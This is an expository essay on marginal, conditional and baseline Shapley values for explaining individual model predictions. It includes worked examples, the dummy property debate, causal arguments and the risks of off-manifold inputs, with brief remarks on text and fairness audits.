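# Marginal and Conditional Shapley Values, and What They Mean for Text

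## Shapley values and the problem of absent features

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. A credit model, for instance, might take an applicant's income, age and debts and return a probability of default. An attribution method then scores each feature's contribution to that number. When the input is text, the features are usually words or longer spans, and the number might be the probability that a film review is positive. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the term only for this task of splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions, and distinguish it from broader notions such as explanation or interpretability.

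In a linear model with output β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the natural score for the first feature is β₁x₁, the amount it adds to the sum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this score is the change in output relative to a case where x₁ equals zero. Zero may be an odd value to compare with if, for example, the feature is a person's blood pressure. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such coefficients to read off, so for these models many researchers have borrowed a rule from game theory.

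### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. The rule applies to a coalitional game, which consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives, for every subset S of N (a coalition), the amount those players would earn without the others. For example, the players could be a company's employees, and v could give the company's daily profit for every possible combination of employees who turn up. The problem is to decide how much of the profit made when everyone works each employee deserves.

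Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive one at a time and pay each the amount by which the total rises on arrival. The payment depends on who is already there, so the rule averages over all possible orders of arrival. As a formula, the Shapley value φ_i of player i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out player i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. Game theorists call this i's marginal contribution, but "marginal" has a different meaning in "marginal Shapley value". The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, and n! orders in total. Aas, Jullum and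 Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write out the sum for three players. A player's contribution gets weight 1/3 when nobody else has arrived, 1/6 for each of the two cases with one other player present, and 1/3 when both others are.

Averaging over all orders can credit features that leave-one-out attribution misses. Leave-one-out attribution measures the change in output when one feature is removed and all the others stay. Suppose a crude spam filter outputs 1 if a message contains "prize" or "winner" and 0 otherwise, and a message contains both. Removing either word alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out attribution gives both words zero. Under Shapley's rule, whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

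The stronger argument for the rule is a uniqueness theorem. It is the only way of dividing the total that has these four properties:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gain from having everyone present.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Additivity.** If two games are combined by adding their earnings, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two.
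- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

When the players are features, v(N) is the model's output f(x) for the input being explained, and v(∅) is its output when no feature is known, which is usually its average prediction. By efficiency, the Shapley values sum to the difference between these two outputs. In an example from Aas and colleagues, a model predicts the probability that a certain driver will crash, and the Shapley values explain the difference between that probability and the mean over all drivers.

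The theorem picks out one division for each game, but it doesn't determine which game represents a given model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reviews the ways researchers had turned models into games, finds that they give very different results, and concludes that this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little harsh, since the theorem still rules out other ways of summarising the same game. But it can't justify choosing one game over another, because each game's Shapley values have the four properties relative to that game's own v.

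### What a model outputs when features are missing

Most models cannot run on part of an input. A function of ten numbers, for example, is undefined when only four are given. Computing v(S) therefore requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent, and that decision defines the value function. Some early work trained a separate model for every subset of features, but twenty features would require more than a million models, and the result would explain the whole collection of models instead of the one in use.

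So nearly everybody keeps the original model and fills in other values for the absent features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, and showed that three choices define each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the effects. Shapley's formula determines only the third. Below, x is the input being explained, x_S is the part of it in the coalition S, and X_rest is the remaining features, treated as random.

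The simplest filling is a fixed reference input b, which gives baseline Shapley values:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

Known features keep their own values and absent ones take their values from the reference input b, so a single run of the model gives v(S) exactly. The difficulty is choosing b. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model of height, weight and gender with an all-zeros baseline. A man's gender gets a credit of zero if the data code male as 0, but −10 if they code male as 1 and the model is rewritten to give identical predictions. Using the average input as the reference avoids this dependence on coding, but it compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female.

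Marginal Shapley values replace the single reference with a whole population:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E means the average, and X_rest follows its own distribution regardless of what x_S is. In practice one takes a row from the training data, overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many rows. Each row serves as a baseline in turn, so a marginal Shapley value is an average of baseline ones. Note that all the absent features come from the same row. Whatever relations hold among them survive, and only their link to the known features breaks. (A harsher variant, the product of marginals, draws every absent feature separately and breaks those relations too.)

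Conditional Shapley values keep the link:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The conditional value is the model's average output over cases that agree with x on the known features, S. With a large enough table, one could average the model's outputs over only the rows that match x on S. Real tables soon run out of matching rows. In Chen, Covert and colleagues' example, there may be nobody else in the data who is exactly 5.879 feet tall. Conditional values therefore nearly always need a further model of how the features depend on each other.

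The difference is easiest to see with two features that constrain each other. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of age and having a driving licence. Suppose the input is a twelve-year-old without a licence, and only the age is known. The marginal value function samples licence status from the whole population, so it runs the model on some twelve-year-olds with licences. The conditional value function samples it only from twelve-year-olds, none of whom have licences.

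A licensed twelve-year-old lies off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data occur. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) explains the geometry behind the term. Suppose that a few hidden variables, d in number, generate all n features with only a little noise. A data point can then move in only d directions and still look like data, so the points lie close to a d-dimensional surface inside the n-dimensional space. Combining some values from one point with some from another generally produces a point off that surface. The paper gives the example of a handwritten digit in which some pixels are kept and the others come from randomly chosen digits, leaving scattered fragments that no one would write. An off-manifold input like this is one kind of out-of-distribution input, meaning an input unlike those the model was trained on,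 and training has not determined how the model should behave there.

Each value function goes by several names, and the names don't line up in any obvious way:

| Value function | Source of the absent features | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one fixed reference input | BShap, single-reference |
| Marginal | the data, whatever the known features are | interventional, off-manifold, random baseline (RBShap) |
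| Conditional | the data, given the known features | observational, on-manifold, conditional expectations Shapley (CES) |

The term "interventional" reflects a causal reading of the marginal version by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, who treat filling in a feature as an intervention on the program's input. The phrase "conditional expectation" does not always refer to the conditional version. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use it for both, calling the conditional version an "observational" conditional expectation and the marginal version an "interventional" one.

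SHAP, the most popular name of all, can refer to either conditional or marginal values. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined them by the conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they then assumed that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal expectation. As a further shortcut, they suggested also assuming that the model is linear, which turns it into a baseline value at the average input. Much of the software therefore computed something other than the conditional definition. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for tree models, default to the marginal value function, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Readers have to check the settings to find out which kind of "SHAP values" a published paper reports.

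### Where the two agree, and a case where they don't

Lundberg and Lee's shortcut does no harm when the independence assumption is true. Written as an integral, the conditional value function is

v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) p(x_rest | x_S) dx_rest

where p(x_rest | x_S) is the probability density of the absent features given the known ones. The marginal value function is the same integral with p(x_rest) in its place. If the features are independent, knowing x_S tells nothing about the rest, the two densities are equal, and so v(S) is the same for every coalition. Identical games have identical Shapley values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues confirm this on the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1): with independent features centred on zero, both versions give credits of 1, 2 and 3.

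Independence is rare in data that people collect from the world, however, and even a very small model is enough to show what happens without it. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 0·x₁ + 2·x₂

so that the model ignores the first feature completely. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation ρ is 0.8, and the input under explanation is (1, 1). Suppose also that they follow a joint normal distribution. Then the expected value of either feature, given the other, is 0.8 times that other one.

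There are four coalitions. With no features known, the average output is 2 times the mean of x₂, which is 0. With x₂ known, the output is 2 whatever the value of x₁, so it is also 2 with both known. The marginal and conditional value functions agree on these three coalitions and differ only on the one that contains x₁ alone. The marginal function draws x₂ independently of x₁, so x₂ averages 0 and the value is 0. The conditional function draws x₂ given x₁ = 1, so x₂ averages 0.8 and the value is 1.6.

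| Coalition S | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| x₂ only | 2 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

Two features can be added in two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two contributions. In the marginal game, x₁ adds 0 and x₂ adds 2 in either order, so their Shapley values are 0 and 2.

In the conditional game, x₁ adds 1.6 if it comes first and 2 − 2 = 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.8. The second feature adds 2 if it comes first, but only 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 if it comes second, because x₁ has already contributed 1.6. Its average is 1.2, so the credits are (0.8, 1.2). Both pairs of credits sum to 2, as efficiency requires, but the conditional pair gives two-fifths of the credit to x₁, which the model multiplies by zero.

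Baseline values also depend on the reference here. With b = (0, 0), they match the marginal credits, (0, 2). With b = (0, 1), both credits are zero because the input's second feature equals the reference's.

The same steps work for any linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with two standardised features of correlation ρ. The conditional value of knowing x₁ alone is β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁, the value of knowing x₂ alone is β₀ + β₂x₂ + β₁ρx₂, and averaging over the two orders gives the formulas that Rozenfeld reports:

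φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The first term in each formula is the marginal Shapley value, and the second moves credit from one feature to the other. The formulas require a straight-line relation between the features, which the normal distribution guarantees but means, variances and a correlation alone do not. The transfer is zero when ρ = 0. As ρ approaches 1, the two features become copies of each other, and their credits in the worked example approach an even split of (1, 1), even though the model uses only one of them.

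The transfer can also make one feature's credit larger in magnitude than the model's whole output. For the input (1, −1), an unusual pair when the correlation is 0.8, the output is −2, and the formulas give φ₁ = 0.8 and φ₂ = −2.8. When x₁ comes first, knowing that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output to 1.6, so x₂ is credited in that ordering with the whole drop from 1.6 to −2.

Conditional values still satisfy the null player property, which gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, because x₁ does add something in the conditional game, where v rises from 0 to 1.6 when x₁ becomes known. They violate a requirement about the model itself, that a feature which never changes the model's output should receive zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi call this the dummy property and hold that an attribution method ought to satisfy it. Marginal values do satisfy it. The 0.8 measures how much knowing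 x₁ helps someone predict the model's output, and people disagree about whether an explanation should include that. The marginal method has a drawback that this example doesn't show. To find v for x₁ alone, it runs the model on pairs such as (1, −2), which hardly ever occur together. This does no harm with a linear function, which behaves the same way there as anywhere else, but a neural network may behave differently on such inputs.

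With text, the choice of value function comes down to asking what the model would have output if a given word had been absent. Covert and colleagues link removal methods in general to subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge a cause by imagining it absent. For a model that only counts words, a missing word has a count of zero, and a message with one word fewer is still an ordinary input. A model that processes words in order has no natural equivalent of that zero. In the review "The film was not good", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while replacing it with a mask token leaves a visible gap, and models respond differently to different ways of removing a word. A marginal draw would insert the fourth word of some other review, which might produce "The film was Tuesday good". A conditional draw would pick a word that people do write in that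 position, perhaps "really" or "very", and quite possibly "not" again.

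## The case for marginal values: crediting only what the model uses

In the worked example of two correlated features, the conditional method gave a credit of 0.8 to a feature that the model multiplies by zero. Supporters of marginal values regard that 0.8 as a mistake. They want an attribution to describe how the model turns its inputs into an output, and the correlation between the two features is not part of the model.

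### Randomising an input

This idea is older than SHAP. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick imagined a moving company that uses a classifier to decide whom to hire. Two of its inputs, gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, correlate with each other and with the hiring decisions. If the classifier relies on lifting ability, the company may have a legal defence of business necessity, so an auditor needs to know which of the two it uses. The classifier approves 20% of women, and this rate stays the same when the auditor replaces the gender in each woman's record with a random value. Doing the same with lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%, so the auditor concludes that lifting ability influences these decisions more than gender does.

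The random values come from the whole population, regardless of the rest of the woman's record, and this breaks the correlation. Randomising one input at a time can miss joint effects, as leave-one-out attribution did with the spam filter, so Datta and colleagues randomise sets of inputs together and divide the joint effect using Shapley's formula. They count what is lost as inputs become random, while the formulas above count what is gained as inputs become known, but both give the same Shapley values. For one person's output, their measure is the same as the marginal Shapley value.

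They also trained four kinds of classifier, with and without gender as an input, on a dataset of census incomes and another of arrests among young people. For logistic regression, leaving gender out hardly changed the correlation between gender and the classifier's output, which went from 0.218 to 0.215 on incomes and from 0.265 to 0.253 on arrests. But the measured influence of gender fell to zero, from 0.036 on incomes and 0.135 on arrests. It had to, since a classifier can't respond to an input it doesn't receive, so this is more an illustration than a test. It does show that a correlation is poor evidence of whether a model uses a feature.

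### From the do-operator to the marginal expectation

Janzing and colleagues used the same idea to argue for which value function is right. They use the do-operator, notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The ordinary conditional expectation E[Y | X₁ = x₁] is the average of Y over the cases in which X₁ happens to equal x₁. The expression E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] would be the average of Y if someone set X₁ to x₁ from outside. The two differ whenever something else affects both X₁ and Y.

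Their derivation starts by distinguishing a real-world feature, X̃_j, from the corresponding input to the program, X_j. For example, X̃_j could be a person's age and X_j the number in the age field. Normally X_j = X̃_j, because someone has copied the feature's value into the input.

Next, they treat the inputs as causes of the output, Y = f(X₁, …, X_n). Here Y is the number the program returns, such as a predicted probability of a crash, not the crash itself. No input causes another. Overwriting the age field doesn't change the licence field, and the two fields correlate only because the real features they represent do.

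Now suppose that someone sets the inputs in coalition S to the values x_S. This cuts the link between those fields and the person they used to describe. The remaining fields still come from real people, so X_rest keeps its usual joint distribution p(x_rest), along with any relations among the remaining features. Averaging the output over that distribution gives

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) p(x_rest) dx_rest = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

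The right-hand side is the marginal value function. When S contains only age, the derivation concerns records in which someone has changed the age to twelve, whereas the conditional density p(x_rest | x_S) describes people who are twelve.

Because the intervention is on the program's inputs, the result requires no causal model of the world. Age might cause licence-holding, or some third factor might cause both, and the formula would be the same. The only causal knowledge it uses is that the inputs determine the output. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) declines to separate features from inputs, and brings the causal relations among real features into the explanation.)

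If this is right, Lundberg and Lee had the correct formula but presented it as an approximation to the wrong one. Janzing and colleagues say they wrote their paper partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately, as Aas and colleagues had tried to do.

Rozenfeld extends the argument by treating the conditional value function as an intervention. If setting x₁ also shifts the distribution of x₂, the calculation treats x₁ as a cause of x₂, yet for the coalition that contains only x₂, it treats x₂ as a cause of x₁. He shows that with two features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of the credits under these two opposite causal assumptions. He concludes that the conditional approach mistakes correlation for causation and is fundamentally flawed.

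I don't think that conclusion follows unless v(S) has to be the result of an intervention. v(S) can also be the best prediction of the output by someone who knows only x_S. Learning that a person is twelve changes what one should expect about the licence, without assuming that either causes the other. The derivation shows that marginal values correctly describe what the program would output if someone set some of its inputs, but it leaves open whether an explanation should describe that.

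### Why conditional values break the dummy property

The strongest reason to choose that question is the dummy property, which conditional values violated in the linear example. A feature i is a dummy if f(x_i, x_rest) = f(x′_i, x_rest) for all values of x_i, x′_i and x_rest. The property requires that such a feature get zero credit. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) calls this requirement "uninformativeness".

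Marginal values satisfy the dummy property, which says that a feature the model ignores gets no credit. Adding such a feature i to a coalition S means overwriting its random values with x_i. This doesn't change any output, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, and i gets zero.

Janzing and colleagues give a counterexample to the conditional version that is even simpler than the linear one above. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal each other, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. If x₂ becomes known first, x₁ must also be 1, so the conditional expectation rises from 1/2 to 1. If x₂ becomes known second, the expectation doesn't change. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ 1/4, half of the total credit, although the function doesn't depend on it.

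As in the linear example, this doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because his axioms apply to the coalition game v and not to the model f. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that v depends on the data distribution as well as on f, so f can have a property that v lacks.

They worry that this could mislead an audit. If a company excludes a feature from its model, as required, a conditional analysis may still give that feature substantial credit, and a reader would wrongly infer that the model uses it. They found the same effect on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model kept three of ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement) and gave the other seven a coefficient of zero. Conditional values computed from the training data still credited those seven, while baseline values gave them no credit.

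The problem also occurs in engineering, where analysts use Shapley's formula to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), an input that the model does not use can receive a share of the variance if it correlates with inputs that matter. The paper advises analysts to study the correlations beforehand and exclude any such input.

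Conditional credits can even move in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = 100x + y, with three equally likely data points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, but working through their example gives y a conditional credit of about +16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so observing y = 0 raises the expected value of x. The marginal credits for the same two inputs are −0.67 and +0.33, which rise with y.

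Two of their other complaints are weaker. They say that conditional credits don't add up when two models are added together, but their example leaves the unused feature out of each separate game and includes both features in the combined one. If both features are players in every game, the credits add up, so the example is another case of the dummy failure. They also show that if none of an input's values occurs elsewhere in the data, every feature gets equal credit whatever the model does, because the only matching row is the input itself. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. That is a good reason not to estimate conditional expectations by looking for exact matches in a table, but it is not an objection to the definition.

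### The numerical experiments

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional Shapley values numerically. They used linear functions, f(x) = α₀ + Σ α_j x_j, because they could work out the correct answer in advance. Feature j contributes α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) to the difference between the output and its average, and they measured a Shapley value's error as its distance from that amount.

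Two experiments used simulated, normally distributed data, so the conditional distribution was known exactly. The first had three features, one with a coefficient of zero. Each of its 1,000 runs drew the other coefficients, the covariances and the input at random. The second repeated this with ten features, three of which had zero coefficients. A third experiment used real data from smartphone motion sensors, with 10,299 rows and 561 features. Each of its 1,000 runs picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three. The marginal values came from the SHAP package and the conditional ones from Aas and colleagues' method, which estimates the conditional distribution by giving more weight to rows close to the input.

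They present the errors as histograms, without averages, and conclude that the marginal expectation is the better choice. In the simulations, the most precise marginal results came mostly from the features with zero coefficients. This is expected, because overwriting a feature that the function ignores doesn't change the output, whatever sample one uses.

This is weak evidence, though, because the conclusion is built into the yardstick. In a linear function, adding feature j to any coalition changes the marginal v by exactly α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), so the marginal Shapley value must equal the "correct answer" apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional values lie from marginal ones (plus, for the smartphone data, the error in estimating the conditional distribution). Anyone who thinks a correlated feature deserves some credit would reject the yardstick. The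 experiments also can't reveal any harm from unrealistic inputs, because the functions are linear.

### A fixed baseline instead of a population

Sundararajan and Najmi agree that conditional values are unsatisfactory, but they prefer a single fixed baseline to an average over a population. They reach this view after cataloguing nine ways researchers had applied Shapley's idea. Two of these divide up something other than a single prediction, such as how well a regression fits its data. The others differ in whether they retrain the model, which distribution they assume for the features, and whether they use a reference input.

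They analyze four methods from the catalogue: the conditional, marginal and baseline Shapley values, and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the effect of each feature's small changes along the way. This amounts to cutting every feature into many tiny steps and treating each step as a player. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients can give different results even for simple functions. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), the total to divide is 216. Baseline Shapley gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36, which matches the 5:1 ratio of the inputs.

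They argue for baseline Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem about f itself, adapted from the economics of cost-sharing. The theorem is that, under some technical conditions, baseline Shapley is the only method with the dummy property, linearity, symmetry and two further properties. One is that changing a feature's units or zero point, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its credit. The other, demand monotonicity, is that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower that feature's credit either. Conditional values violated demand monotonicity in the 100x + y example.

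The units requirement is consistent with Chen and colleagues' example, in which a man's credit for gender depended on whether the data coded male as 0 or 1. The theorem requires converting the baseline along with the data, but in their example the baseline stayed at zero while the meaning of zero changed from male to female.

The theorem is an improvement on citing Shapley's original one, but it doesn't settle which method to use, because integrated gradients has a uniqueness theorem too. That theorem replaces demand monotonicity with a requirement that credits be proportional to the inputs in certain cases. Neither theorem determines which baseline to use, and Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in that freedom. A bank that refuses someone a loan, for example, can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets zero credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant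 could change. Datta and colleagues had already suggested using person B's values instead of random ones to explain why person A's result differs from B's.

Often there is no such natural comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. When no single baseline is compelling, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many, which gives marginal values.

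One objection to averaging is that it can violate symmetry. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the input (2, 2), the features have equal values and play the same role in f, but their credits are 1 − p and 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the first gets 0.1 and the second 0.9. Marginal and conditional values are the same when features are independent, so the objection, if valid, applies to both.

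Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal credits make sense. The attribution explains why the output differs from its average, and a value far from its mean contributes more to that difference than one close to it, while a value at its mean contributes nothing. They add that the coalition game isn't symmetric here, because knowing only x₁ gives x₁ + E[X₂], while knowing only x₂ gives x₂ + E[X₁].

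I find this reply convincing. Baseline Shapley's own symmetry property applies only when the two features have equal baseline values, and the equivalent condition for a population is that they have the same distribution. But a supporter of conditional values could make a similar argument about the dummy property. If a value's rarity can affect its credit because the explanation is relative to a population, then the correlations in that population should be able to affect it too. Janzing and colleagues would have to answer that a dummy has no effect on the output, whereas an unusual value of a feature that the model uses does. That distinction is reasonable, but it rests on the view that an explanation should be about the program's inputs and their effects, which the axioms alone don't require.

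### What a marginal value of zero shows

The dummy property guarantees that a feature the model ignores gets zero credit, but a feature the model uses can also get zero credit for a particular input. In a linear model, for example, an applicant with exactly average income gets zero credit for income, however heavily the model weights it. Determining whether the model uses a feature therefore requires looking at many inputs.

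Proxies cause more trouble. A lender that refuses loans by neighbourhood, which is called redlining, can exclude people of one race without recording anyone's race. If the model ignores race or doesn't have it as an input, race has a marginal value of zero for every applicant, and the credit goes to the postcode. This describes the model accurately, but it would be a serious mistake to read it as evidence that race makes no difference to who gets a loan.

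*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the disagreement about such cases. Adler and colleagues (2018) argued that crediting indirect influence is useful because a feature's information can reach the model through other features. Merrick and Taly (2019) found it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the function. I think both have a point, but a conditional credit for race would not reveal whether the model used race itself or a proxy, and an auditor may need to know that.

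Conditional values would also miss some cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example in which x₁ is equally likely to be 1, −1, 2 or −2, the protected attribute is x₂ = x₁², and the model is a linear function of x₁ alone. The marginal value of x₂ is zero because the model doesn't use it, and the conditional value is zero because x₁ averages zero in both groups. But if the model outputs x₁, the outputs are ±1 in one group and ±2 in the other. A lender who approves everyone above 1.5 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. So zero credit for a protected attribute does not prove demographic parity, which requires the outputs to have the same distribution in every group.

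A better approach is to explain a different quantity. Datta and colleagues measured how much randomising each input changed the gap in outcomes between men and women. In their income classifier, marital status affected that gap more than sex did. This method still intervenes on the program's inputs, but it identifies the proxy, which a reader could not infer from a zero for sex.

The causal language can also lead readers to mistake a cause of the model's output for a cause of the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream sales and drownings. A model may predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure in its input, though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that the average effect of changing one input, with the others held fixed, identifies the direct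 causes of the real outcome if the model has learned the conditional probabilities exactly, there are no unobserved variables, and no feature is a consequence of the outcome. Those conditions are demanding, and a marginal Shapley value on its own supports only claims about the model's output.

### Whether impossible inputs matter

The marginal method runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a twelve-year-old with a driving licence. Rozenfeld treats this as a practical problem caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and expects that people can often fix it at least in part. He thinks the theory behind marginal values is sound.

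I think the problem goes deeper, because marginal credits can differ widely between models that give the same output for every input that can occur. Take Janzing and colleagues' two features that always equal each other, and compare the models f = x₁, g = x₂ and h = 11x₁ − 10x₂. All three give the same outputs on real data. At (1, 1), the marginal credits are (1/2, 0) for f, (0, 1/2) for g and (5.5, −5) for h, while the conditional credits are (1/4, 1/4) for all three. Even whether a feature counts as a dummy depends on impossible inputs, because the definition covers every combination of values.

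Supporters of marginal values can answer that the three programs are different and that their explanations should reflect this. The strength of this answer depends on whether the features could take different values once the model is in use. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that measure the same thing, one of the sensors may fail. The output of f would then depend entirely on the first sensor, and h would magnify any difference between the two readings about tenfold. An engineer would want to know that in advance, and the conditional credits would hide it. But if the software creates x₂ by copying x₁, the two can never differ, and the credits of 5.5 and −5 describe behaviour that will never occur.

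## The case for conditional values: testing the model only on realistic inputs

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional expectation. The values are the steps by which the expected output moves from its average to f(x) as features become known. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, assumed independent features to make the calculation easier, and this assumption led to the marginal formula that Janzing and colleagues defend.

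Aas and colleagues set out to estimate the conditional expectation in the definition. They kept Kernel SHAP's method of approximating Shapley's sum over coalitions but replaced its method of estimating v(S), the only part that assumed the features were independent. They preferred the conditional expectation because they thought v(S) should be as close as possible to f(x) when only x_S is known, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest average squared error. Their motive was also practical, because the law can require companies to explain automated decisions, and ignoring the dependence between features can give "very wrong" explanations even of a linear model.

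"Very wrong" here means far from the conditional values. In one simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, the average error of a Shapley value was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for their best method, but they had defined the true values as the conditional ones. The experiment shows that Kernel SHAP estimates conditional values poorly, which Janzing and colleagues would accept. It is circular in the same way as the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, except that it favors conditional values and theirs favor marginal ones.

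Still, the choice of method can matter a great deal to the person receiving the explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, one group raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional method, but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the correct credits in this case, but a bank would have to choose which explanation to give the customer.

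Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, a package for conditional values, and report that almost all the other packages they reviewed compute only marginal ones. They think marginal values remain common because they are simpler to compute and easy-to-use software exists for them. They object that marginal values can depend on the model's output for implausible inputs, which has little practical relevance.

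### Outputs that training leaves undetermined

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training data, and testing checks it on more data of the same kind. Neither does much to constrain the model's output for combinations of features that never occur. The marginal method averages such outputs into v(S), so the credits depend on outputs that nobody trained the model to get right and that it won't produce in use.

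Suppose a model predicts the probability that someone will stay in hospital next year, using only sex and pregnancy. Half the population are women, and a tenth of the women are pregnant. The model outputs 0.1 for anyone who isn't pregnant and 0.5 for a pregnant woman. It also outputs some number c for a pregnant man, but no patient record can help determine what c should be.

We can now explain the output for a pregnant woman. With neither feature known, v is the average output, 0.12. With only her sex known, the marginal method draws pregnancy from the whole population, and v is still 0.12. With only her pregnancy known, it draws sex from the whole population, so half of its runs describe pregnant men and v is 0.25 + c/2. With both known, v is 0.5. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives sex a credit of 0.125 − c/4 and pregnancy a credit of 0.255 + c/4.

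| Output for a pregnant man (c) | Marginal credit for sex | Marginal credit for pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Being a woman therefore raises her risk, lowers it or makes no difference, depending on c, the model's output for a pregnant man, though no such patient exists. The conditional credits are 0.01 for sex and 0.37 for pregnancy whatever c is, because everyone who is pregnant in the data is a woman.

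*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) is the source of the pregnant man example. It criticises permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column in the data and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Permutation importance scores the whole model, not one prediction, but the shuffling produces the same kind of input that the marginal method uses when every feature except one is known. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them would make it produce outputs for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

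They tested the consequences on simulated data with a known linear formula and ten features. The first five features all had a coefficient of 1, and in one setting x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. Over 50 simulations of 2,000 observations each, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, whose coefficient was 1.2. The rankings were correct when all the features were independent, and also for linear models with correlated features, so the distortion requires both correlation and a flexible model.

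A simpler simulation shows where the distortion comes from. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise. A second feature, x₂, has no influence on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the data lie along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, a random forest learns fairly well that only x₁ matters. Shuffling x₂ sends many points into the empty corners, where one feature is large and the other small. There, each tree predicts the average of the training points in the same region, which may come from either end of the diagonal. The forest's output therefore varies with x₂, and x₂ appears important. Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that their outputs differed sharply from one another at points away from the diagonal.

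This is good evidence that marginal credits can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world from a model, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model, since the forest does respond to x₂ in the corners. This defence of marginal credits is harder to make for the neural networks. Networks that learned the same relationship from the same kind of data can still differ in the corners, so an explanation that includes those differences partly reflects chance differences in training.

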